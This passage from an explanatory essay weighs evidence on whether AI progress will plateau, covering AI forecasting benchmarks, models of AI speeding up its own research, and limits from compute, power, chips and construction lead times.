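The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. Lasting persuasion may have a limit that better arguments in a single conversation cannot overcome, though nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

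### Evidence on forecasting

In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI but projected that AI might overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute made a stronger claim in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records at predicting world events. ForecastBench asks for probabilities of events that have not happened yet, so models cannot have seen the answers in training. Epoch AI explains that some questions come from prediction markets and that a program generates the rest from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and the economy.

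Parity here means that the scores of several models are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' scores, which doesn't show that they are equal. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. Comparing them with today's AI scores requires a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable each month. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the dispute, but the objection is sound. People forecasting now could also use AI tools that did not exist in 2024.

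AI systems have also competed directly with people at forecasting. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, ahead of hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The winning developer said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system. Hindustan Times cautions that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters and that the cup covers only four months, while many institutions need forecasts for years ahead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with a company that makes AI forecasters, likewise compares such results to exhibition matches.

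The evidence so far has not contradicted Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. AI now forecasts about as well as trained forecasters, but it has not been shown to be clearly better than the best of them. This result is equally consistent with a limit just above human ability and with a rising trend that happens to be passing the human level now.

Some evidence points to a nearby limit. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters receive the current market price, which combines many people's judgements. Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, human or AI, had beaten that price after correcting for the number of comparisons. The price might be close to the best possible forecast, or the forecasters might have useful information but not yet know how far to depart from the price.

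Daniel Reeves makes a similar case based on a 2010 study he co-wrote, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film revenues. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sports leagues deliberately match teams evenly, so their results are unusually hard to predict. In the sports data, the markets scored 0.04 Brier points better than a forecaster who always says 50%. On Metaculus, where most questions concern world events, professional forecasters score 0.13 points better than that baseline. A limit estimated from sports would therefore have been too low for geopolitics.

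Scott Alexander, who wrote the reply, guesses where the limit lies. On his rough scale, an average person scores 0, the best specialised AI forecasters 30, professional superforecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. If AI improved on top people by as much as markets improved on simple models in Reeves's study, it would reach 56. If it improved by as much as the best team of forecasters did on ordinary superforecasters, it would reach 65. Both projections rest on loose analogies and do not measure how much of the future is predictable. Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top people at about 70%.

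AI's forecasting performance also depends on the kind of question. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander says that about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts he spoke to still thought AI was behind top superforecasters on these questions.

Forecasting results from the next year or two should help show whether AI has a limit near human ability. If it does, the scores of new systems should cluster slightly above those of the best people. If scores keep rising on new questions instead, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction will be wrong. Even a clear plateau in forecasting would be little evidence of a limit in engineering or mathematics, where chance plays a much smaller part.

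### Growth without a ceiling

A quantity with no ceiling can still almost stop growing. Consider two imaginary measures of capability after t years:

A = log₂(1 + t)

B = 100 × (1 − e^(−t/50))

Suppose one measure of AI capability, A, has no ceiling, but each further unit takes about twice as long as the one before. A reaches 1 after one year, 2 after three, 3 after seven and 4 after fifteen. Another measure, B, can never reach 100. Yet after ten years B is at 18 and A is at 3.5, and A would need about 10³⁰ years to pass 100. For planning over the next few decades, how fast each measure grows matters much more than which one has a ceiling.

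The persuasion results show shrinking returns. An increase from 12 to 37 factual claims per conversation came with about 4 more points of persuasion. If this pattern continued, another 4 points would take over 110 claims, and the next 4 would take about 350. Participants would run out of time or patience long before the formula reached a limit.

Capability that depends on the logarithm of compute behaves the same way. If every tenfold increase in compute adds one unit of capability, then capability rises steadily for as long as compute grows tenfold each year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute has been growing at about that rate. If compute instead grew by the same fixed amount each year, the yearly gain in capability would shrink towards zero. If compute stopped growing, capability would too, even if it had no ceiling. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capability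 grows logarithmically with compute or in proportion to it.

The absence of a known ceiling therefore counts only against predictions that AI will run into a limit at or just above human ability. The persuasion experiments make such a limit less plausible as a general rule, though AI's forecasting ability may yet turn out to have one. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 prediction is unaffected, because they expected developers to stop enlarging their models when the gains were no longer worth the cost.

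## Whether AI can speed up its own research

A more capable AI system can help researchers build its successor, whereas a faster aircraft does not help engineers design the next one. If AI helps enough, its progress could speed up instead of levelling off, even after the supply of researchers and chips stopped growing. Many people call this recursive self-improvement. Some use the term for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, and others only for one that improves itself without people.

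Feedback also occurs in other technologies. Engineers have designed processors on computers for decades, so each generation of chips has helped produce the next. As *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points out, better chips run the design tools more efficiently, yet chip progress has not spiralled out of control. Smartphone sales and capabilities grew explosively from 2010 until the market became saturated around 2015. If AI differs from these technologies, it must be because its feedback is stronger.

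### How strong the feedback has to be

Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as a speeding up of AI progress that AI systems can bring about without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, and let the pace of discovery be the amount by which research raises A in a year. The strength of the feedback, E, is the percentage by which the pace of discovery rises when A is 1% higher and the outside inputs stay the same. If E is constant, then

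growth rate of A = g × A^(E − 1)

where g is the growth rate when A equals 1. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(E − 1), so progress accelerates only if E is above 1. A 1% higher level of technology has to raise the pace of discovery by more than 1%, because a smaller rise would leave the percentage growth rate lower than before.

Suppose that the first doubling of A takes 12 months:

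| Feedback strength E | Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by | Second doubling takes | Fifth doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 14.8 months | 27.6 months | 30 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.15 | 10.4 months | 6.9 months | 5.8 years |

With a feedback strength of 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that the formula gives infinite efficiency in less than eight years. No real technology can reach infinite efficiency, so the strength would have to fall at some point. With a strength of 0.7, growth keeps slowing, but efficiency still rises about a thousandfold in 30 years. Feedback too weak to accelerate growth can therefore still keep a technology improving for decades.

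For AI, the strength has two parts:

E = a + b × c

The first part, a, is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones. It is below 1 if each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The second part describes AI's help with research. A 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by c%, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up discovery by b%.

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. But even full automation of AI research might not be enough, because ideas could become harder to find faster than the machines improved. Even without full automation, AI that did part of the research could accelerate progress for a while, if its contribution grew quickly enough.

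### Why chips did not run away

In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much harder ideas become to find. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by 2014 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Progress per researcher therefore fell by about 7% a year.

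We can roughly calculate the feedback strength from these figures. Over the period, transistor density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled a little over four times. Each doubling of density therefore raised the effort needed for the next one by about 14%, which corresponds to a strength of 0.8 if twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. The 0.8 already includes the help that engineers got from better computers. Chip progress stayed on trend because the industry kept hiring researchers, and with a fixed number of them it would have slowed a little with every doubling.

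AI could change this by supplying the researchers. If an AI system could do everything a human researcher does, making it 1% more efficient would let the same chips run 1% more researchers. That would raise the strength by up to 1. If ideas in AI got harder to find only as fast as they did in chips, the strength would total about 1.8, far above the threshold. Faster processors never had this effect because they could not replace the engineers.

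### Returns to software research

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a toy model to show how progress could either speed up or fizzle out if AI could do all the research and the amount of hardware stayed fixed.

In a simple example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and its first two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers need only a month and a half. If each doubling keeps needing 1.5 times as many papers as the last, progress becomes infinitely fast after eight months. But if each doubling needs three times as many papers, successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. Progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last, because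 the number of researchers doubles each time.

The useful quantity to measure is therefore how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if the answer is more than one. This return has the same threshold as the feedback strength but a different scale, so the two numbers are not interchangeable. For graphics processors, the return from 2006 to 2022 was about 5. Forethought collects central estimates for several kinds of software, most of them from Epoch AI:

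| Software | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |

The estimate for image recognition ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also allow for improvements that multiply one another, such as better training combined with better tools, and for new capabilities that don't show up in efficiency figures. Each of these could as much as double the return. Their overall estimate is 1 to 4, which they reduce to 0.5 to 2 because the amount of hardware was growing in all these fields.

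The size of this last reduction is a judgement, and it may be too small. If efficiency grew only 1.3-fold a year without more compute, instead of threefold, the return would fall by about three quarters, to between 0.25 and 1. The 1.3-fold figure comes from small-scale experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, but those experiments left out post-training.

A return below 1 could still bring a burst of progress. If software first doubled in a month under fully automated research, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days at a return of 0.7. Forethought calculates that software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year before growth became much slower.

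### Whether current models meet the condition

Cunningham and colleagues start from today's models, which assist researchers but do not replace them. They break the condition into three factors:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of algorithms on AI capability > 1

They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a tenfold increase in compute has been associated with a gain of about 15 points, and they assume that a tenfold improvement in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

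A 10% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.6 points to the index. For the next 10% to come as quickly, those 0.6 points have to raise research productivity by about 10%, or roughly 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each point has raised productivity so far by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers said that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold improvement is about 9% a point. At 15% a point, they would have been more than nine times as productive.

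The 9% figure is probably too high for the period as a whole. It comes from people's own impressions, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2–4% per point. Research also needs compute, so it does not speed up by the same factor as the engineers do.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If AI had made engineers twice as productive five points ago and four times as productive now, each of the last five points would have raised productivity by 15%. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the effect has grown, as it did between earlier generations of models. They conclude that feedback from AI into its own research is probably not yet enough to accelerate progress by itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

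The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate of current productivity. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimated in February 2026, the return to research is about 2.1 and each point has to add only 7–8%, so the reported 9% would meet the condition. If efficiency would grow only 1.3-fold a year without more compute, each point would have to add about 90%. Research inputs may also have grown more than threefold a year since companies began running AI agents on a large scale, which would lower the return and raise the threshold.

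Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, links his chart of the feedback to the same model but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the numbers Cunningham and colleagues use imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. Much of the gap could come from how much one trusts the engineers' reports. If the other numbers from Cunningham and colleagues are kept, a shortfall of 5 to 10 times would mean that AI had made research only 30–60% more productive over the 16 points, instead of four times as productive. A gain of 30–60% is close to the lower end of METR's survey.

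Naam also argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that developers may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. This is an argument against an intelligence explosion, but it also makes an early plateau less likely. Chip makers had to hire 18 times as many researchers to stay on trend. AI developers could use AI to do part of the additional research, even if it never helped enough to accelerate progress.

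### Efficiency and capability

These calculations treat AI research as a single quantity. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough weak researchers could replace a strong one. On that assumption, a large enough group of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

In Tadepalli's own model, research consists of many tasks, and AI can do only some of them. AI's capability is the share of research tasks it can do, and its efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. With fixed hardware and staff, research accelerates only if both improve fast enough.

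If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks AI cannot do. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, even unlimited AI labour on half the tasks would raise research output only about sixfold. If the tasks could not replace one another at all, output would only double. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so the total supply of AI labour does not grow.

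Tadepalli calculates one return for efficiency and another for capability, each of which has to exceed 1. The compute needed for a fixed result has been falling about 2.5-fold a year while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07 for efficiency. Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks, so he uses METR's time horizons and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. After removing the growth that came from more compute, he gets a return of 3.45 for capability.

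Both numbers are very uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs from ranges that cover the published estimates, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of the sets. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the figure depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the sets, which is a more reliable result. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

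The capability return depends on how well METR's horizons represent real research. On OpenAI's internal tasks, the implied 50% horizon grew at close to the pace Tadepalli assumes, but the 80% horizon would take almost two years to double at its measured pace, which would make the capability return about 0.6. The 80% figures are rough, but they raise the possibility that capability is the bottleneck wherever research needs reliable work.

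The model also leaves out compute for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

### Compute for experiments

Researchers have to test new algorithms, which takes compute. If AI multiplied the number of researchers while the supply of chips stayed fixed, each would have fewer chips for experiments. Researchers could make up for some of this by choosing their experiments more carefully. How much they could make up depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If it were below 1, research effort would approach a ceiling however many researchers AI added.

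Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how each company's research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Companies increased compute per employee by much more than the relative price of compute fell. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

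Their other version counts experiments instead of calculations. It assumes that useful experiments must get larger as the largest models do, because a result from a tiny model may not hold for a huge one. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

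The same history can give different answers depending on whether compute is counted in calculations or experiments. Suppose that the price of a calculation falls tenfold while the compute in a leading training run grows 1,000-fold. An experiment at the scale of the leading model then costs 100 times as much. To keep running the same number of these experiments per researcher, a company has to buy 1,000 times as much compute for each researcher. The growth in calculations suggests that the company readily replaces labour with compute as compute gets cheaper. But the company has also kept running the same number of experiments per researcher at 100 times the price, which suggests that it could not do without them.

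The data are insufficient to determine which count is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of leading-scale experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs used 10%.

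Forethought gives several reasons to think that AI researchers could work around the shortage of compute. They could find bugs before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and learn more from small models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that each experiment needs. If somebody could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher could experiment at that scale.

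Reducing the compute each experiment needs would help less if the size required for useful results kept rising. When better algorithms make small experiments more powerful, they improve the leading model in the same proportion, so the company can run no more experiments at that model's scale than before. Small experiments are also least informative about algorithms whose advantage grows with compute, as the transformer's did. A chip shortage would therefore probably hinder work on prompts, software tools and short training runs less than it would hinder the search for a replacement for the transformer.

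AI may also speed up some parts of research and not others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts that end when the parts AI hasn't sped up become the bottleneck. If training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, reducing one's compute use to zero only doubles the overall efficiency. Similarly, if a program already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed, further optimization can at most double its speed.

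### Training time and data

Even if chips were plentiful, a new model would still take time to train. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord shows that growth can approach infinity in finite time only if the time for one turn of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential without this.

Training time matters sooner if progress starts out faster. In the earlier example with a feedback strength of 1.2, the first doubling takes a year, and efficiency has to rise about 8,000-fold before doublings take less than two months. A two-month training run would hardly matter until then. If automated research began with software efficiency doubling every month, the same training run would matter immediately.

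Developers could use some of each efficiency improvement to shorten training. In Forethought's example, a company could use a 30-fold improvement to train a new model three times faster with ten times more effective compute. Some improvements, such as better tools and prompts, need no long training run. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent one.

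Data is another possible constraint. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the optimistic view that AI would first automate its own research, where programs can check much of the work, and then create the data and practice environments it needs to learn other skills. In fields where programs can't check the work, AI would probably have to learn much more from each example than it does now.

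AI research might speed up more than other work does. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own research needs only the narrow kind. If broad capabilities depended on scarce data, coding benchmark scores could rise quickly while AI's usefulness in messier jobs improved slowly.

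### Evidence from inside the companies

AI companies have begun to publish measures of how much AI contributes to their research. Anthropic reported that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. This is a poor measure of progress, since agents may write more code than a task needs. Anthropic also tested whether its models could decide better than human researchers how to continue a piece of AI research. Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Such decisions are closer to what the feedback loop requires, though making one good decision is easier than running a whole project.

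OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less. The increase shows that OpenAI found coding agents worth the compute, but it doesn't measure how much faster its research became.

The broadest measure comes from Anthropic. As Tadepalli describes it, the company divided its research on models into 378 categories, weighted them by the staff time spent on each, and rated how far AI had automated each one. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and has not published the list of tasks or their individual ratings, so outsiders cannot check the total.

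As a rough estimate from Tadepalli's formula, research output would rise at most 2.2-fold if unlimited AI labour did 26% of research tasks and people did the rest unaided. The true limit could be higher, because Claude also assists with work it does not lead.

None of these measures directly shows whether AI progress has sped up. Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its pace, and Naam saw no sign of acceleration in September. But METR's later assessment found that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR as saying it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

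This weakens Naam's claim, at least for one company and for tasks with checkable answers. *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports that Anthropic also told investors it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to the post, researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected that Anthropic removed so much data from the public version that outsiders can't judge the result, and that its spending on compute has been growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR's finding about training compute only partly answers the objection about spending, because a company can also spend more on experiments and on running AI agents.

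A doubled pace does not show that the feedback strength is above 1. The condition requires outside inputs to stay fixed, and Anthropic's did not. Using many coding agents would speed up research for a while even if feedback were weak, as hiring many researchers would. With a strength of 0.7, progress would then slow unless the company kept adding compute or people. Acceleration would be self-sustaining only if improvements in the models kept raising the pace.

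Forecasters have nevertheless taken the assessment seriously. In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, shortened its timelines after METR's assessment. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year.

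Economists still disagree with many of the forecasters. Noahpinion describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The same was true of chips, so progress could still accelerate if AI can supply enough of the extra research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks it can. He compares AI research to mathematics, where persistence and a superhuman capacity for work recently took AI from simple errors to major results. The comparison is weaker where AI research needs expensive experiments, since checking a proof doesn't require training a large model.

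Companies can also use AI to expand and improve their hardware. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more compute, and AI can help design and manufacture chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that a loop including software, chip technology and chip production is very likely to accelerate eventually, even if the software loop alone is too weak to do so. But each added stage slows the loop, because new chip designs and factories take longer to produce than new code.

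## Chips, power, capital and the other physical inputs

Automated research, larger training runs and longer reasoning all use chips, which need factories, electricity and money. AI progress requires these inputs to grow very quickly because its scaling laws are power laws. For each equal improvement, developers have to multiply their compute rather than add a fixed amount.

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Toby Ord shows how steep this can be. He uses the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published at OpenAI in 2020, under which a model's loss is proportional to

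C^(−0.05)

where C is training compute. Halving the loss therefore takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times. On OpenAI's own chart, the loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises a millionfold. Ord adds that better algorithms make every target cheaper by some factor but leave this pattern unchanged, so the next halving still takes a million times as much compute as the last. The transformer may be an exception, since Gundlach and colleagues found that it had a better exponent than the LSTM.

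The millionfold figure overstates how hard scaling is, because it includes the part of the loss that no model can remove. Under Hoffmann's formula, halving the avoidable part takes about 90 times the compute with the rounded 2022 constants, or about 50 times with the replication's constants. But even at the lower figure, halving the avoidable loss three times takes 125,000 times the compute.

Loss is also a poor guide to usefulness. A model can learn to solve hard problems while its average loss hardly changes, and Ord points out that financial returns may grow much faster than technical measures of quality. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and each was clearly more capable. If customers will pay enough for such improvements, revenue from each model can finance the next until something other than money runs short. Scaling can therefore be a good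 investment despite the paradox, but AI progress by this route depends on supplies that multiply year after year.

### Ceilings and limits on growth

Heat put a ceiling on processor clock speed. A chip maker could not get a processor of the same design to run at 40 gigahertz by waiting longer or paying more. The supply of electricity has no such ceiling in practice, because power companies can build more plants every year. But its growth rate is limited, because they cannot build four times as many plants each year as the year before.

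A limit on growth delays progress instead of ending it, though the delay can be long:

| Growth in compute per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|
| 4-fold | 20 months |
| 2.6-fold | 2.4 years |
| 2-fold | 3.3 years |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years |
| 1.15-fold | 16 years |

For anyone planning for the next decade, the last row differs little from a plateau, so it matters how far growth would fall and whether the cause is physical, financial, or legal and political. More money can ease a financial limit, and a change in law or public opinion can ease a legal or political one, but neither can ease a physical limit.

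### Electric power

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, estimates the largest training run that each input would allow, to determine whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It measures chip supply in equivalents of the H100, the Nvidia GPU that was then the standard for training.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
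|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to be the first bottleneck, followed by chips. Epoch estimated what would be possible, not what companies would choose to do. OpenAI, for example, probably chose to train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

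The power estimate starts from Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 16,000 H100s. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needed up to 1,700 watts, so the whole run needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed 24-fold, to about 200 times what Meta used. That is roughly 6 gigawatts, about the output of six large nuclear reactors.

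Six gigawatts is a small fraction of the 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity in the United States, but few industrial sites use more than one gigawatt. Epoch expected US AI data centres to grow from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 30 by 2030. It guessed that the largest company would have a third of the 2030 total and could use 80% of its share for one training run, or 8 gigawatts spread over many sites.

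The total power used by AI data centres has grown faster than Epoch expected. Computer Weekly's *Habilidades da IA aceleram, mais a confiança do público cai* (2026) cites a Stanford AI Index figure of 29.6 gigawatts, about the peak demand of New York State. That figure probably covers the whole world, while Epoch's covers only the United States. But Epoch's path implied only about 7 gigawatts by early 2026, so the United States would be ahead of it even with a third of the 29.6 gigawatts. This does not show that one company could gather 6 gigawatts for a single training run.

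In some places, getting a grid connection is now a more pressing problem than generating capacity. The blogger daveshap, in *Why AI is slowing down in 2026*, reports that large US data centres commonly wait five to seven years to connect to the grid, so a project that applied today might not open until 2032 or 2033. He also cites a forecast from S&P Global and 451 Research that US data centres would need 75.8 gigawatts in 2026. At Epoch's central estimate of 15% annual growth, capacity would have reached only about 53 gigawatts.

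The queue delays new applicants, but it doesn't stop projects that already have a connection or companies that generate their own power. Epoch estimated that a company willing to pay for new gas or solar plants could expand its supply within three to five years, at about 40% of the cost of the GPUs they would power. Money can therefore solve most of the power problem, but local opposition may be harder to overcome that way. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Utilities can object too. When Amazon wanted 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside one of its data centres in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to limit it to 300, arguing that the deal avoided the shared costs of the grid.

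### Chips and memory

In 2024, the bottlenecks in chip supply were high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor, and advanced packaging, the step that joins the two. Epoch expected planned factories to provide about 100 million H100 equivalents for a single training run by 2030. That was ambitious, since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made only one to two million H100s in 2024. But each newer chip counts as several H100s, so the number of physical chips would not have to grow as much as the number of H100 equivalents.

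Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with almost all of the chips coming from one manufacturer in Taiwan. A war or an earthquake there could suddenly cut supply, however much developers were willing to pay.

Growth in computing capacity may already be slowing. Epoch estimated that capacity rose 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, below the earlier average, though the two figures may count chips differently. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article on Epoch's estimates, explains why the capacity to run AI agents grew faster, 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1). Agents work with long passages of stored text, so their speed depends on the size and speed of a chip's memory and its links with other chips, as well as on its arithmetic. Epoch rates Nvidia's GB300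 at eight times the older H200 for this work, a much larger advantage than in peak arithmetic. By mid-2026, the GB300 and its close relatives provided about 73% of the world's capacity for agents but only 50% of its peak arithmetic speed.

Chip makers found a way to provide more of what users wanted than the raw speed suggested, as they did by adding cores after clock speeds stalled. Epoch doesn't expect another jump as large, and estimates that Nvidia's next design will be about 2.2 times as good as the GB300. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier. If additions keep growing at that rate, total capacity can't keep growing 4.6-fold for long. The index also measures potential rather than actual output. In a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half of its predicted output.

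If the largest training run grows fourfold a year while the supply of chips grows 2.6-fold, the run must either last longer or use a larger share of the chips each year. That share cannot exceed 100%, and companies do not want runs longer than about a year, because better methods would make the model outdated before it was finished. Training compute can therefore outgrow the supply of chips for some years, but its growth must eventually slow to the same rate.

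### Communication delay

Delay inside the training run is the closest to a purely physical limit. In pretraining, the computer processes a batch of text, adjusts the parameters, and only then starts the next batch. For each batch, signals must pass through every layer of the network and back, often between chips. If each update takes at least a second, a nine-month run can fit at most about 24 million updates, however many chips it uses.

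Larger batches put more work into each update and spread it across more chips, so the delay matters less. But beyond the critical batch size, extra text barely improves the update. Larger models also have more layers for signals to pass through, which lengthens the delay. Epoch calls the resulting limit the latency wall and estimates that it would cap training runs at somewhere between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP.

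Even the low end of this range is 15 times the size of the training run that Epoch expected to be feasible by 2030. The speed of light sets a minimum delay between two chips, but much of today's delay comes from network equipment and the way chips are connected, both of which engineers can improve. The wall also applies only to a single training run. A company can run millions of copies of a finished model side by side, and none has to wait for the others, though each copy still has to reason one token at a time.

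### Construction times

How fast supply can grow depends partly on how long things take to build. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Epoch AI argues that each larger step in compute has a longer lead time, which is the time between planning a project and deploying the model it produces.

| Investment in compute | Main task | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent GPUs | almost none |
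| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy GPUs | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase adds about a year of delay. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase at once. They will pay for a smaller one, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide about the next, so each delay also postpones the increases that follow.

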